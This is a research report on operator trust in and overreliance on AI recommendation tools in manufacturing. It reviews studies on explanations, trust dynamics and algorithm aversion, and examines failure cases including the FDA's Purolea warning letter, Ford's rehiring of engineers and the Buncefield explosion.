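The effect may be even smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, such as from unclear random assignment or dropping participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where the true effect could easily be zero.

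The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered (including heatmaps), 0.07 for those that show similar examples, and −0.02 for those that show what would have to change for the AI to reach a different verdict. Haag argues that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task. The contrast between circuit boards and X-rays is consistent with this view, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

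An average close to zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In the second chocolate experiment, the boxes nearly eliminated one kind of mistake and almost doubled another, yet the average error rate, counting each of the five cases equally, was 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them. Haag's analysis measures overall accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations reduced overreliance in some studies and increased it in others.

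Haag's average provides little evidence about machine settings, because it excludes tasks with continuous answers, such as choosing a temperature. It also excludes experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as in the chocolate and egg experiments. Senoner and colleagues note that most earlier experiments used lay people or students, often on simplified tasks, so the average may understate how much explanations can help people who know their product. But their own lay participants benefited nearly as much as the factory staff, which suggests that the task matters more than expertise.

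A plant considering heatmaps should therefore check how closely its inspection resembles the one at Siemens. If defects are local and visible, and inspectors have a good part to compare with, a large improvement is plausible. For other tasks, it is safer to assume that the explanation will add very little to the benefit of the AI's prediction.

### Feeling informed and judging better

Heatmaps and charts can be hard to read, so developers have started adding explanations written by language models. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested such explanations with 128 people online. Participants looked at seven charts and heatmaps, once without an explanation and once with one written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. One of the seven was a heatmap from the Siemens experiment. Another was a chart of what drives product quality in manufacturing, with a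 cloud of coloured dots for each factor, which got the lowest ratings for understanding.

With the text, participants' agreement that they understood how the model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their trust in its prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings improved for all seven pictures, and people with the least experience of such charts gained the most. Those who felt they understood more also tended to trust more, which could account for nearly all of the increase in trust.

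Truss and colleagues did not ask participants to decide whether any prediction was right, so the results show that people felt better informed, but not that they judged predictions better. Better-calibrated trust would rise for right predictions and fall for wrong ones. A general rise in trust could also occur if the text were simply persuasive.

There is some reason to suspect that the explanations persuaded participants rather than helped them judge the predictions. The researchers instructed the language model to end with how the picture helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text beside the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is true of the Siemens experiment, but it doesn't help a participant decide whether this particular board has a defect. After reading it, a participant could reasonably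 trust the prediction more, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

The same text did include guidance for checking that an inspector could use. It placed the marked area near a connector on the left of the board, suggested checking there for a missing, wrong or misaligned part, and noted that the heatmap shows where the model found an anomaly, not what kind of defect it is. A version with only this guidance might raise trust less but improve decisions more. To find out, researchers would have to show people both right and wrong predictions, with and without the text, and count how many of each they accepted. They should also include some misplaced heatmaps, because a language model may describe the wrong area as fluently as the right one.

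## What makes operators trust a tool, and what makes them stop?

People tend to trust a tool if it has worked well, they understand it and they believe it is meant to help them. They often stop trusting it after a visible mistake, especially one they could not have predicted. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and forecasting experiments outside factories, and only a little from people who run production.

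### What trust depends on

The usual definition of trust in automation comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on pilots, drivers, plant operators and others. The review describes three kinds of information that people use to decide how far to trust a system: its performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). All three matter for a tool that recommends settings for an injection-moulding machine.

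Performance is how well the tool has worked so far. For example, 46 of its last 50 recommendations might have produced good parts. That record is a good guide to the next job only if the job resembles the earlier ones.

When operators have no track record to go on, it helps to know how the tool works. An operator who knows that the tool's recommendations are based on past runs on the machine, and that recommendations beyond those runs are guesses, can be careful when it recommends unusual settings, without knowing the mathematics.

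An operator who knows the tool's purpose knows what it is good for. If the developer built it to shorten cycle times, someone making precision parts should check its cooling times, because a part that leaves the mould too soon can warp. Purpose also covers motives, so operators who think the firm bought the tool to replace them may distrust it however well it performs.

Trust based on only one kind of information is fragile, according to research on interpersonal trust that Lee and See cite. For example, an operator who knows only the tool's track record can't tell whether a bad result with a new material was a fluke or a sign that the tool can't handle that material.

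A new tool has no record in the plant, so early trust has to come from something other than past performance. In one simulation, participants who had read what an automatic controller was for had high trust in its purpose from the start. Appearance also affects trust. Pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, which is a reason to be wary of putting a realistic 3D animation beside a recommended setting.

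### How trust changes with use

Early experience with a tool has a lasting effect on trust. In a study that Lee and See review, drivers trusted an automated system that started out unreliable and then improved less than its later performance deserved. People who expect a system to be perfect may also abandon it when they find that it isn't. A firm that introduces a tool before the tool has enough data, or promises that it is never wrong, may lose its operators' trust for a long time.

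Trust also lags behind performance. In simulated plants, a first-order differential equation described the change well. In its simplest form, it is

d*T*/d*t* = (*P* − *T*)/*τ*

where *T* is the operator's trust, *P* is the level at which trust would settle if the tool kept performing as it does now, and *τ* is the time it takes to close about 63% of the gap. A model of this type, which also included past reliance, explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how much participants relied on the automation.

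Suppose an operator's trust is 80 out of 100, the tool gets worse and now deserves only 40, and *τ* is five shifts. Trust is still 73 after one shift and 55 after five, so the operator trusts the tool too much. If the vendor then fixes the fault completely, trust is back to only 71 after another five shifts, so the operator now trusts the tool too little.

In practice, trust may recover even more slowly, or never fully, because someone who goes back to manual control stops seeing how the automation performs. Operators who accept bad settings from a recommender see the scrap, but those who reject good settings never learn what they would have produced. One remedy is to try some of the rejected settings in short test runs and show operators the results.

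The predictability of a tool's errors matters as much as their size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. If a tool always recommends a mould temperature 5 °C too high, operators can subtract 5 °C. A tool that is unpredictably 2 °C too high or too low is more accurate, but operators can't correct for the error. Lee and See also report that a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently, so people can distinguish between parts of a system if they can see which one failed.

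People's confidence in their own ability also affects how much they trust a tool. Drivers lost more trust in a navigation system after it made errors in a city they knew than drivers did in an unfamiliar one. By analogy, an operator with twenty years on a press may stop using a tool after one bad setting, while a new colleague keeps using it because they would otherwise have to guess. The experienced operator's reaction is sensible only if they choose better settings than the tool does.

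### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes drop a tool even when it performs better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments run in a university laboratory and online. In one, 361 people forecast how well business students would do and could earn up to $10 for accuracy. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students.

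The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

This does not mean that people dislike algorithms from the start, since most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of forecasting experiments, found that the aversion disappeared as the AI error reported to participants became smaller.

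None of these participants were operators at work. They forecast things they knew little about and had no machine to protect, and in the 2015 experiments they had to use the model for every forecast or for none. An operator can usually accept one recommendation and reject the next, so after the tool makes a mistake, the operator may check it more instead of abandoning it.

### A small power to change the result

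A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its output. Participants forecast students' percentile ranks on a maths test (a rank of 70 means scoring higher than about 70% of students). They knew the model was off by 17.5 points on average.

| Allowed change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model: laboratory (288 people) | Chose the model: online (816 people) |
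|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 points | Not tested | 68% |
| Any change, but to only half the forecasts | 73% | Not tested |

People were nearly as willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two points as when they could adjust them by up to ten. With the two-point limit, they changed the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. People who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than those who could not, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who had been free to adjust the forecasts were more likely to choose the model again after seeing how they had done.

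A configuration tool could let operators change recommended settings within limits, as the prototype screen by Mendoza and colleagues does. Those limits would have to be based on what the process can tolerate. A two-point change hardly matters in a forecast that is typically off by 17.5 points, but a two-degree change in melt temperature may ruin a part.

People used the model more when they could make adjustments, and this helped because the model was better than they were. The same feature could make operators more willing to use a bad tool, even when their changes are too small to correct its mistakes.

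### What is known about factory staff

In a well-known 1988 study that Lee and See draw on, Shoshana Zuboff observed workplaces that were introducing computers. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, while groups with more computer experience trusted them more. Their trust began with trial and error, then came to depend on understanding the technology, and finally became a kind of faith. One operator, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and smell and the colour of the fire, said of the computerised version, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

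He was uncomfortable partly because a screen of numbers had replaced the evidence he knew how to use, so he could no longer check the system against his own knowledge of the process. The technology has changed completely since 1988, but a tool that displays only a recommended value creates the same difficulty. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) say in *Trust in AI* that a lack of trust still holds back AI in manufacturing because ordinary users find it hard to understand.

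False alarms reduce trust. People respond more slowly to warnings after some have proved false. When defects are rare, most of the parts that even an accurate inspection model rejects can be good, and an operator who keeps finding nothing wrong with them may conclude that the model is useless. Explaining this to operators before the model goes live would help.

What colleagues and managers say can matter as much as experience. In one experiment, a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the slowdown in people's responses. In a plant, a shift leader's praise might likewise make operators trust a poor tool, or one story about a broken spindle might make the next shift distrust a good one. Afroogh and colleagues reviewed 329 papers and list managers' endorsement as one influence on whether people accept AI, and surveillance and loss of human control as sources of distrust.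 The papers come from many fields, so the review doesn't show how much each factor matters to operators.

Fear of surveillance or replacement could also affect reliance without changing trust. If managers use the tool's log to see who overrides it, operators may accept settings they doubt, because nobody will blame them for following the system. If operators expect the firm to cut jobs once the tool works, they have a reason to reject good recommendations or withhold what they know. In either case, the log would be misleading about what operators think of the tool.

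Responsibility may matter too. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person but was actually the same controller. Their trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over when they knew it was a machine than when they thought it was a person. One explanation Lee and See mention is that people see themselves as responsible for what a machine does, but share responsibility with a human colleague. An operator who will be held responsible for scrap has good reason to want the final decision.

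### Do overrides help?

Senoner and colleagues ran an experiment with factory staff who inspected circuit boards at Siemens with help from an AI. As a rough estimate, the published percentages imply that about a quarter of the staff's overrides were right when they saw only the AI's score, and well over half were right when they also saw a heatmap.

That experiment had no consequences for production, though. Dietvorst and colleagues (2016) cite several studies of business forecasting in which people often made an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them. They also cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, some of them in manufacturing, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. But sales forecasters have much the same data as the algorithm, whereas an operator may have seen a worn cutter that the tool has no data on.

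To find out whether overrides help, a plant would need to log the reason for each one and the quality of the parts that followed, not just the number of overrides. It would also need to run a random sample of the rejected settings in safe trials. Inspection is easier to study, because someone can re-examine a part after the operator and the AI disagree about it.

### People and optimisers at different stages

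The right amount of trust in a tool can change during a single job. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) compared engineers with Bayesian optimisation in a simulated task at Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. To etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide, players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, gas flows and temperature. They had to bring six measurements within tolerance at the lowest cost. Each recipe (a combination of settings) cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000.

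Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. Three optimisation algorithms then made 100 attempts each, starting with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of the process. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it cost $739,000.

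The engineers made rapid progress at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. Kanarik and colleagues therefore gave the algorithms the best engineer's data up to one of five handover points, with narrower ranges for the settings, and let them finish the job. When the engineer handed over very early, fewer than half of the attempts were cheaper than the engineer alone. At the best handover point, the best algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000, including what the engineer had spent. Handing over later cost more because the engineer's extra recipes helped little.

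The comparison was somewhat unfair to the algorithms, which tested one recipe per batch at a cost of $2,000 each, while the engineers averaged four per batch, or $1,250 per recipe. But the researchers found the best handover point by trying all five, which a plant could not afford to do. They also used a simulation of one process, and the summary of a later talk about the study describes the simulation as "not precisely predictive".

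Early on, the optimiser wasted money in regions that an expert would have avoided, but near the target its calculations were more useful than the expert's intuition. An engineer who trusted it equally throughout would therefore have gone wrong at one stage or the other. Just narrowing the ranges of settings made a random recipe 90 times as likely to succeed (0.27% against 0.003%), so one of the most useful things an experienced person can do is rule out bad settings before the search begins.

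Operators mostly retune processes that already work, and Kanarik and colleagues expect the algorithm to have a greater advantage in that task. More recent tools may also deserve trust sooner because they start with some prior information. For example, the 3D-printer recommender that Wang, Guo and colleagues described in 2025 uses results from other printers.

The experiment also shows how an optimiser could lose people's trust while working properly. The engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes and improved steadily. The algorithms changed many settings at once, gave no reasons, and tried recipes that looked like a step backwards. An operator who mistakes these trials for the tool's best guesses will see repeated failures, which is what made people abandon the forecasting model. Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers will have to resist stepping in.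 Labelling each recipe as a trial or a final recommendation should make this easier.

People can also learn from an optimiser. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an experimenter who followed a rule drawn from an optimiser's data on growing thin semiconductor films. The experimenter adjusted four settings one after another, without the optimiser, and nearly matched its best result after 58 runs. Someone who knows such a rule can check the tool's recommendations against it and use it when the tool fails.

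### Tools that respond to the user's trust

A tool could try to correct trust that is too high or too low. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this idea on lay people answering school science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written cases. Each person answered each of 30 questions alone and then again with advice from a mostly simulated AI. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

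Trust affected how much of an AI's advice doctors accepted, whether the advice was right or wrong. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI argue for its answer when a user's trust was below 5, and give reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this with a small, real language model from 2024 and 30 lay people in each group. Distrustful users rejected 44% of right answers, down from 65%, and very trusting users accepted 42% of wrong answers, down from 56%. Making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance. Showing distrustful users a false message that the "AI is thinking" did not help.

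The results are promising, but the method would be hard to use in a factory. It depends on people rating their trust after every decision, because the researchers could not infer trust well from behaviour. Their best estimate correlated with the ratings at only 0.51. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas an operator may not hear about a bad setting until a customer complains.

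High trust may also be justified. If a tool is almost always right on a familiar material, giving an experienced operator reasons to doubt it could do harm. A warning or a pause would make more sense when the recommendation is doubtful, for example because it lies outside the tool's data. Any such measure needs testing first. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five found the opposite and six found no clear effect.

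### Why more trust can make things worse

When operators trust a tool more, they accept more of its wrong recommendations as well as more of its right ones. Rising trust scores are therefore not always a success, though firms that have paid for a tool and want people to use it may treat them as one. Suppose a campaign to build trust raises the share of right recommendations that operators accept from 80% to 95%, and the share of wrong ones from 40% to 70%. If rejecting a right recommendation wastes 20 minutes and accepting a wrong one wastes four hours, the campaign saves time only if more than 96% of the tool's recommendations are right.

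| Tool is right | Time saved per 100 recommendations | Time lost per 100 recommendations | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 297 min | 72 min | 225 min saved |
| 96% | 288 min | 288 min | None |
| 90% | 270 min | 720 min | 450 min lost |

In this example, the plant would lose seven and a half hours per 100 recommendations by persuading people to trust the tool more, even though it is right nine times in ten. If accepting a wrong setting could injure someone, the tool would have to be far more reliable before persuading people to trust it more made sense.

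Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommend showing operators how the tool has performed in different situations and training them in what affects its reliability. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can tell when to rely on it. The moulding tool, for example, could show a note on the screen that it has done well with new plastic but badly with recycled plastic. Operators might then rate their trust in it lower on average, but they would know which jobs to check.

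## Where has overreliance led to failures in industry?

Few cases are well documented. In the clearest one involving AI, a small drug maker in Michigan used AI agents to write its production documents and sold medicines without first showing that its manufacturing process worked.

News stories often blame AI for a failure without explaining how people used its output. A case should count here only if an official or first-hand account shows that people relied on a tool's output, or took the absence of a warning to mean that all was well, and that this contributed to the failure. The vendor's story about an inspection model that performed badly when a taller operator was beside it does not count, because it doesn't show that anyone shipped bad parts as a result.

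### The drug maker in Michigan

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected its plant from October 28 to 30, 2025, and the agency sent the firm a warning letter on April 2, 2026. According to the letter, published as the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with the agency's rules. The agents wrote:

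- specifications, which set the limits a drug has to meet, for example for strength and purity;
- procedures, which tell staff how to do each task;
- master production or control records, the templates that staff follow for every batch.

These documents determine how a firm makes a drug, much as machine settings determine how a factory moulds a part. A mistake in a master record can affect every batch.

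The FDA identified two failures connected with the AI. The firm had not adequately checked that the documents were accurate and met the rules. It had also distributed drugs without process validation, which means collecting evidence that a process reliably makes products to specification. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required". This wording is the FDA's paraphrase, though some commentators present a version of it as a direct quotation.

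The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). A compliance consultant interviewed in that article considers it the first to discuss AI in quality systems in detail. DLA Piper, in *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), describes it as the first time the agency cited a drug maker for relying improperly on AI to meet manufacturing rules.

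In *What You're Not Told by AI*, an opinion piece on the blog of a pharmaceutical engineering society, Hubmayr sees the case as an example of automation bias. He thinks reviewers look less carefully at a document that seems complete and professional, and that a clean procedure can leave out something as basic as validation without any sign that it is missing.

The letter supports a simpler explanation than automation bias, that nobody at the firm knew the rule. A reader who has never heard of process validation will not notice that it is missing, however carefully they read. Reminding people to stay alert may reduce automation bias, but it cannot teach them a rule they don't know. The letter also does not describe what the firm asked the agent. A direct question about what the law requires before a first sale might have produced the right answer.

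It is hard to know how much difference the AI made, because the plant had many other problems. The investigator saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter, and a loading-bay door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm released finished products without testing them for microbes. It also did not adequately test its ingredients, including some of a type that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere when contaminated. It relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that their tests were reliable, so it seems to have accepted other documents as uncritically as the AI's. A firm like this might have skipped validation even if it had written every procedure without AI. It also had an obvious reason to blame the software.

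The case still meets the criterion. The FDA itself recorded "overreliance on artificial intelligence", and the firm gave the AI's omission as its reason for not validating the process.

The letter reports no injuries, but this is weak evidence that the drugs were safe, because the firm had not done the tests that would have revealed a problem. The firm had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote, but some of its unexpired products were still in distribution. The agency asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications.

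The user in this case was a firm, not a machine operator. In a larger plant, an operator would normally receive a procedure that a quality department had already approved. But like an operator using a configuration tool, the firm used AI for work that would otherwise need a specialist. The FDA told the firm it should hire a qualified consultant.

### Ford's automated quality systems

Ford's case is much bigger and much less clear. According to Quartz (2026), Charles Poon, the company's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters in June 2026 that Ford had "mistakenly" thought it would be enough to introduce AI and feed it the design requirements. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" and not getting the results it wanted, according to HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails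 to deliver*.

Poon's explanation, in The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), is that experienced staff left before anyone had built their knowledge into the systems. Ford then hired, rehired or promoted 350 experienced engineers. They train junior colleagues, improve the data for the AI and correct the tools. A company representative told Rogelberg, in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026), that the engineers also run weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. The hiring took three years, so some of the tools that disappointed Ford probably date from before 2025.

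These first-hand statements show that Ford relied on the tools, but they do not identify a tool that gave a wrong result, a person who accepted it, or a fault that reached a customer. The Ford case therefore meets the first half of the test but only partly meets the second.

The recalls are even weaker evidence, because neither The Next Web nor Rogelberg links any particular recall to AI. The Next Web counts 51 Ford recalls in the first half of 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra describes recall and warranty repair costs as a lagging measure, so a 2026 recall may concern a vehicle Ford designed before it used these tools, or after it had corrected them.

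The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) goes further. The title of its entry, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), presents the link to recalls as a fact. The stated reason for labelling the story an "AI Incident" is that a press article described AI-driven design and production as less effective than expected, leading to quality problems. The evidence doesn't support counting this entry as a case of AI inspection passing faulty cars.

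Ford did not conclude that it should use less AI. One of its systems uses ordinary smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line, with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, according to Rogelberg. In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the research firm JD Power's survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership, up from tenth the year before. It is impossible to tell from the ranking how much the veteran engineers contributed, because Ford also set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests.

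When the smartphone system finds a problem, it alerts an operator, who can correct it before the part moves on. An operator who acts only on alerts won't correct faults the system misses, and Rogelberg's article gives no figure for how many there are.

### Waiting for an alarm at Buncefield

The best account of how such dependence can end in disaster is much older and involves no AI. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, causing a huge explosion. The equipment was conventional automation that measured the level in the tank and raised alarms. It did not recommend settings. But investigators spent more than four years finding out what people had relied on and why, which nobody has done for Purolea or Ford. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the report of the British regulator for major industrial hazards, gives this sequence:

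1. At 18:50 on Saturday, December 10, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres.
2. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck. The screen in the control room showed a constant level while the tank continued to fill.
3. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. It formed a cloud of vapour that spread to about 360 metres across.
4. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the cloud and alerted staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. This started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

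The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but according to the report, the toll could have been worse if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

The tank's three high-level alarms all took their readings from the gauge that had stuck, so none could sound. The supervisors had a "practice of working to alarms", meaning they waited for an alarm instead of following the level themselves. A separate switch should have closed the pipeline automatically, but it did not work. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractors who installed the switch left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

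The three alarms shared a single point of failure, so they were not independent safeguards. A screen for machine settings can have the same weakness. If its predicted defect rate, confidence score and green light all come from one surrogate model, an error in that model can make all three wrong at once.

Comparing the level with the flow could have revealed the fault. At 550 m³ per hour, the lower of the two flow rates the report gives for that night, roughly 1.4 million litres would have entered the tank between the gauge sticking and the overflow. That is almost a quarter of the tank's capacity. But the supervisors could not see the flow rate in that pipeline, and nobody told them when it rose to 900 m³ per hour shortly before the explosion. The screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

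Accounts differ on whether the gauge system could have compared the level with the filling data itself. The COMAH Competent Authority writes that later versions could raise an alarm when the two disagreed. According to a summary from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, the depot already had a function that compared the intended fuel movement with the actual change in level. Staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912 and had not been using it as intended.

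The supervisors relied on the equipment even though they had doubts about it. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Sometimes they freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They also kept an alarm clock in the control room, partly as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, they set a timer because they couldn't trust the gauges and suspected that the backup switches would not stop the flow. One supervisor had asked for a second backup switch.

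The supervisors in that control room would probably have scored low on a trust questionnaire, but they depended on the gauge anyway. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, and controlled only one of the depot's three pipelines. With so little time and no reliable second source of information, they could not protect the depot by distrusting the gauge. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, people with an AI tool may have understood less of what was happening, but at Buncefield even a fully attentive supervisor would have lacked the flow data.

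### What people relied on and what was missing

| | Purolea | Ford | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI agents | AI and other automated quality systems | Gauge, alarms and a cut-off switch |
| What people relied on | Documents, and the absence of any mention of validation | Quality systems based on design requirements | A level reading, and the absence of an alarm |
| Missing check | Review by someone who knew the rules, and process validation | Review by experienced engineers | A working switch, and a comparison of level with flow |
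| How it came to light | Government inspection | Executives' statements to reporters | Explosion |
| Known harm | Untested drugs on the market, no reported injuries | Poor quality, not traced to particular faults | More than 40 injured, a five-day fire and pollution |
| Passes the test? | Yes | Partly | Yes, as older automation |

In all three cases, the missing check would have used knowledge or measurements from outside the tool. Without it, people at Purolea and Buncefield could rely only on the absence of a warning, but a screen may show no alarm either because the tank is safe or because the gauge has stuck.

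Reading the output more carefully would not have been enough in either case, because the petrol level on the screen was plausible and the requirement missing at Purolea left nothing on the page to question. In the textile study, by contrast, people could often have avoided the faulty plans by pressing a button or checking the result.

### Why so few cases are known

This list contains only one clear case involving AI, one partial case and one accident from 2005. Recall filings and accident investigations may well contain others, perhaps under headings such as "inspection failure" or "operator error" that do not mention AI. For several reasons, most failures probably never reach a public record.

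A bad setting usually causes scrap, a slow cycle or a broken cutter. Firms generally have to report serious injuries and dangerous products, but not warped housings or the software that recommended the mould temperature. Even at Purolea, which broke rules that the FDA enforces, the role of AI became known only because investigators visited and the firm told them about it.

Failures can also go unrecorded inside a firm. The depot at Buncefield had an electronic defect log, but none of the 14 occasions when the gauge stuck appeared in it, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff were especially likely to leave a fault unlogged when they could fix the symptoms quickly. An operator who spots an AI tool's bad recommendation and types in yesterday's value has just as little reason to record the problem. Operators on other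 shifts then have no warning and may accept a similar recommendation.

Even when a failure becomes public, commercial secrecy can hide some of the details. In the published Purolea letter, the FDA blacked out text next to both mentions of the firm's AI agents and marked it "(b)(4)", the code for trade secrets and confidential business information. The hidden text may be the product's name. If so, another small drug maker using the same agent has no way of knowing to look for the same omission. Secrecy between business partners can have a similar effect, because a company that sells a drug may not know that its contract manufacturer drafts procedures with AI. Hubmayr recommends that such companies ask their manufacturers whether they do this.

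Court cases delay full explanations of accidents. The board that investigated the Buncefield explosion published its final report in 2008 but had to leave out some of the root causes because criminal proceedings were still under way. Those proceedings ended in July 2010, more than four and a half years after the explosion. If a serious accident involving an AI tool happened in 2024 and led to a similar prosecution, the full explanation might not appear before 2029.

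Failures can also be recorded under the wrong cause. Manufacturers are legally responsible for reviewing what an AI tool produces, so an official finding may describe the failure as a missing review. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but someone searching the records for failures of AI tools could miss the case. Other records may overstate AI's role. Ford lost experienced engineers while relying on disappointing AI, and a database entry that lists only AI as the cause makes the loss of staff look less important than it may have been.

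The Buncefield investigators looked beyond the supervisors' failure to watch the screen and examined the supplier of the switch, the contractor who installed it and the managers who ignored the workload. Prosecutors charged five companies, and Total, the oil company that ran the site, paid £2.6 million in fines. Few plants would spend four years investigating a spoiled batch, so a tool's role in a smaller failure is much more likely to remain unknown.

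A short record is therefore compatible with very different numbers of failures. The figures in this example are invented:

| | If failures are common | If failures are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caused by overreliance in a year | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share in which someone identifies a bad setting or document as the cause | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those in which someone traces it to the tool | 5% | 20% |
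| Share of those that become public | 1% | 10% |
| Public cases | 1 | 1 |

One public case could represent a hundred failures or ten thousand, because nobody has measured what share of failures drops out at each stage before a case becomes public. Better reporting would narrow that range, but even a complete list of failures would not show how risky the tools are unless firms also published how many recommendations their staff followed and how many of those turned out well.

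## How can a recommendation be checked before it is used, and who must check it?

The two most dependable checks are limits that the AI cannot change and a trial run on the real machine. Both work even if nobody in the plant understands the model. Cheaper checks are worth doing first, but each misses some kinds of error. For an ordinary machine setting, the law rarely requires a particular person to do any of these checks. Drug manufacturing is the main exception.

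| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Can an operator do it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the case within the training data? | Extrapolation, use on a new material or site | Drift, wrong goals, differences nobody recorded | Only if the screen shows what the data cover |
| How uncertain is the prediction? | Predictions based on too little data | Errors about which the model is confident | Can read the figure, but may not act on it |
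| What does a simulation show? | Collisions, movements the robot cannot make | Anything the simulator leaves out | Can watch it, but not judge the simulator |
| Do limits outside the AI block it? | Any setting beyond the limit, whatever the cause | Bad settings within the limits | No, the manufacturer or an engineer sets them |
| Does a trial run pass? | Frequent, visible defects | Rare, delayed or seasonal failures | Mostly yes |
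| Who signs? | Missing requirements, wrong goals | Whatever the signer does not know | For the machine and material, not for the model |

### The tool's data and its uncertainty

Comparing a recommendation with the tool's training data takes almost no effort, but checking each setting separately can miss combinations that were never tried. Suppose a moulding tool was trained on runs with melt temperatures of 200 to 230 °C and injection speeds of 20 to 80 mm/s, and staff always injected slowly when the plastic was hot. A recommendation of 228 °C and 75 mm/s is within both ranges, yet no past run resembles it. A better display would show the three or four most similar runs and how the parts turned out, which an operator can judge without knowing how the model works.

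The data also won't reveal a difference that nobody recorded. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026), by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a tool that a European drug company built to grade the risk of deviations (departures from the approved way of making a product). Each grade looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A review of several months' results showed that one site's deviations had always been graded low or medium risk. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave a low grade when words such as "sterile" were missing, so it graded some high-risk deviations wrongly. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

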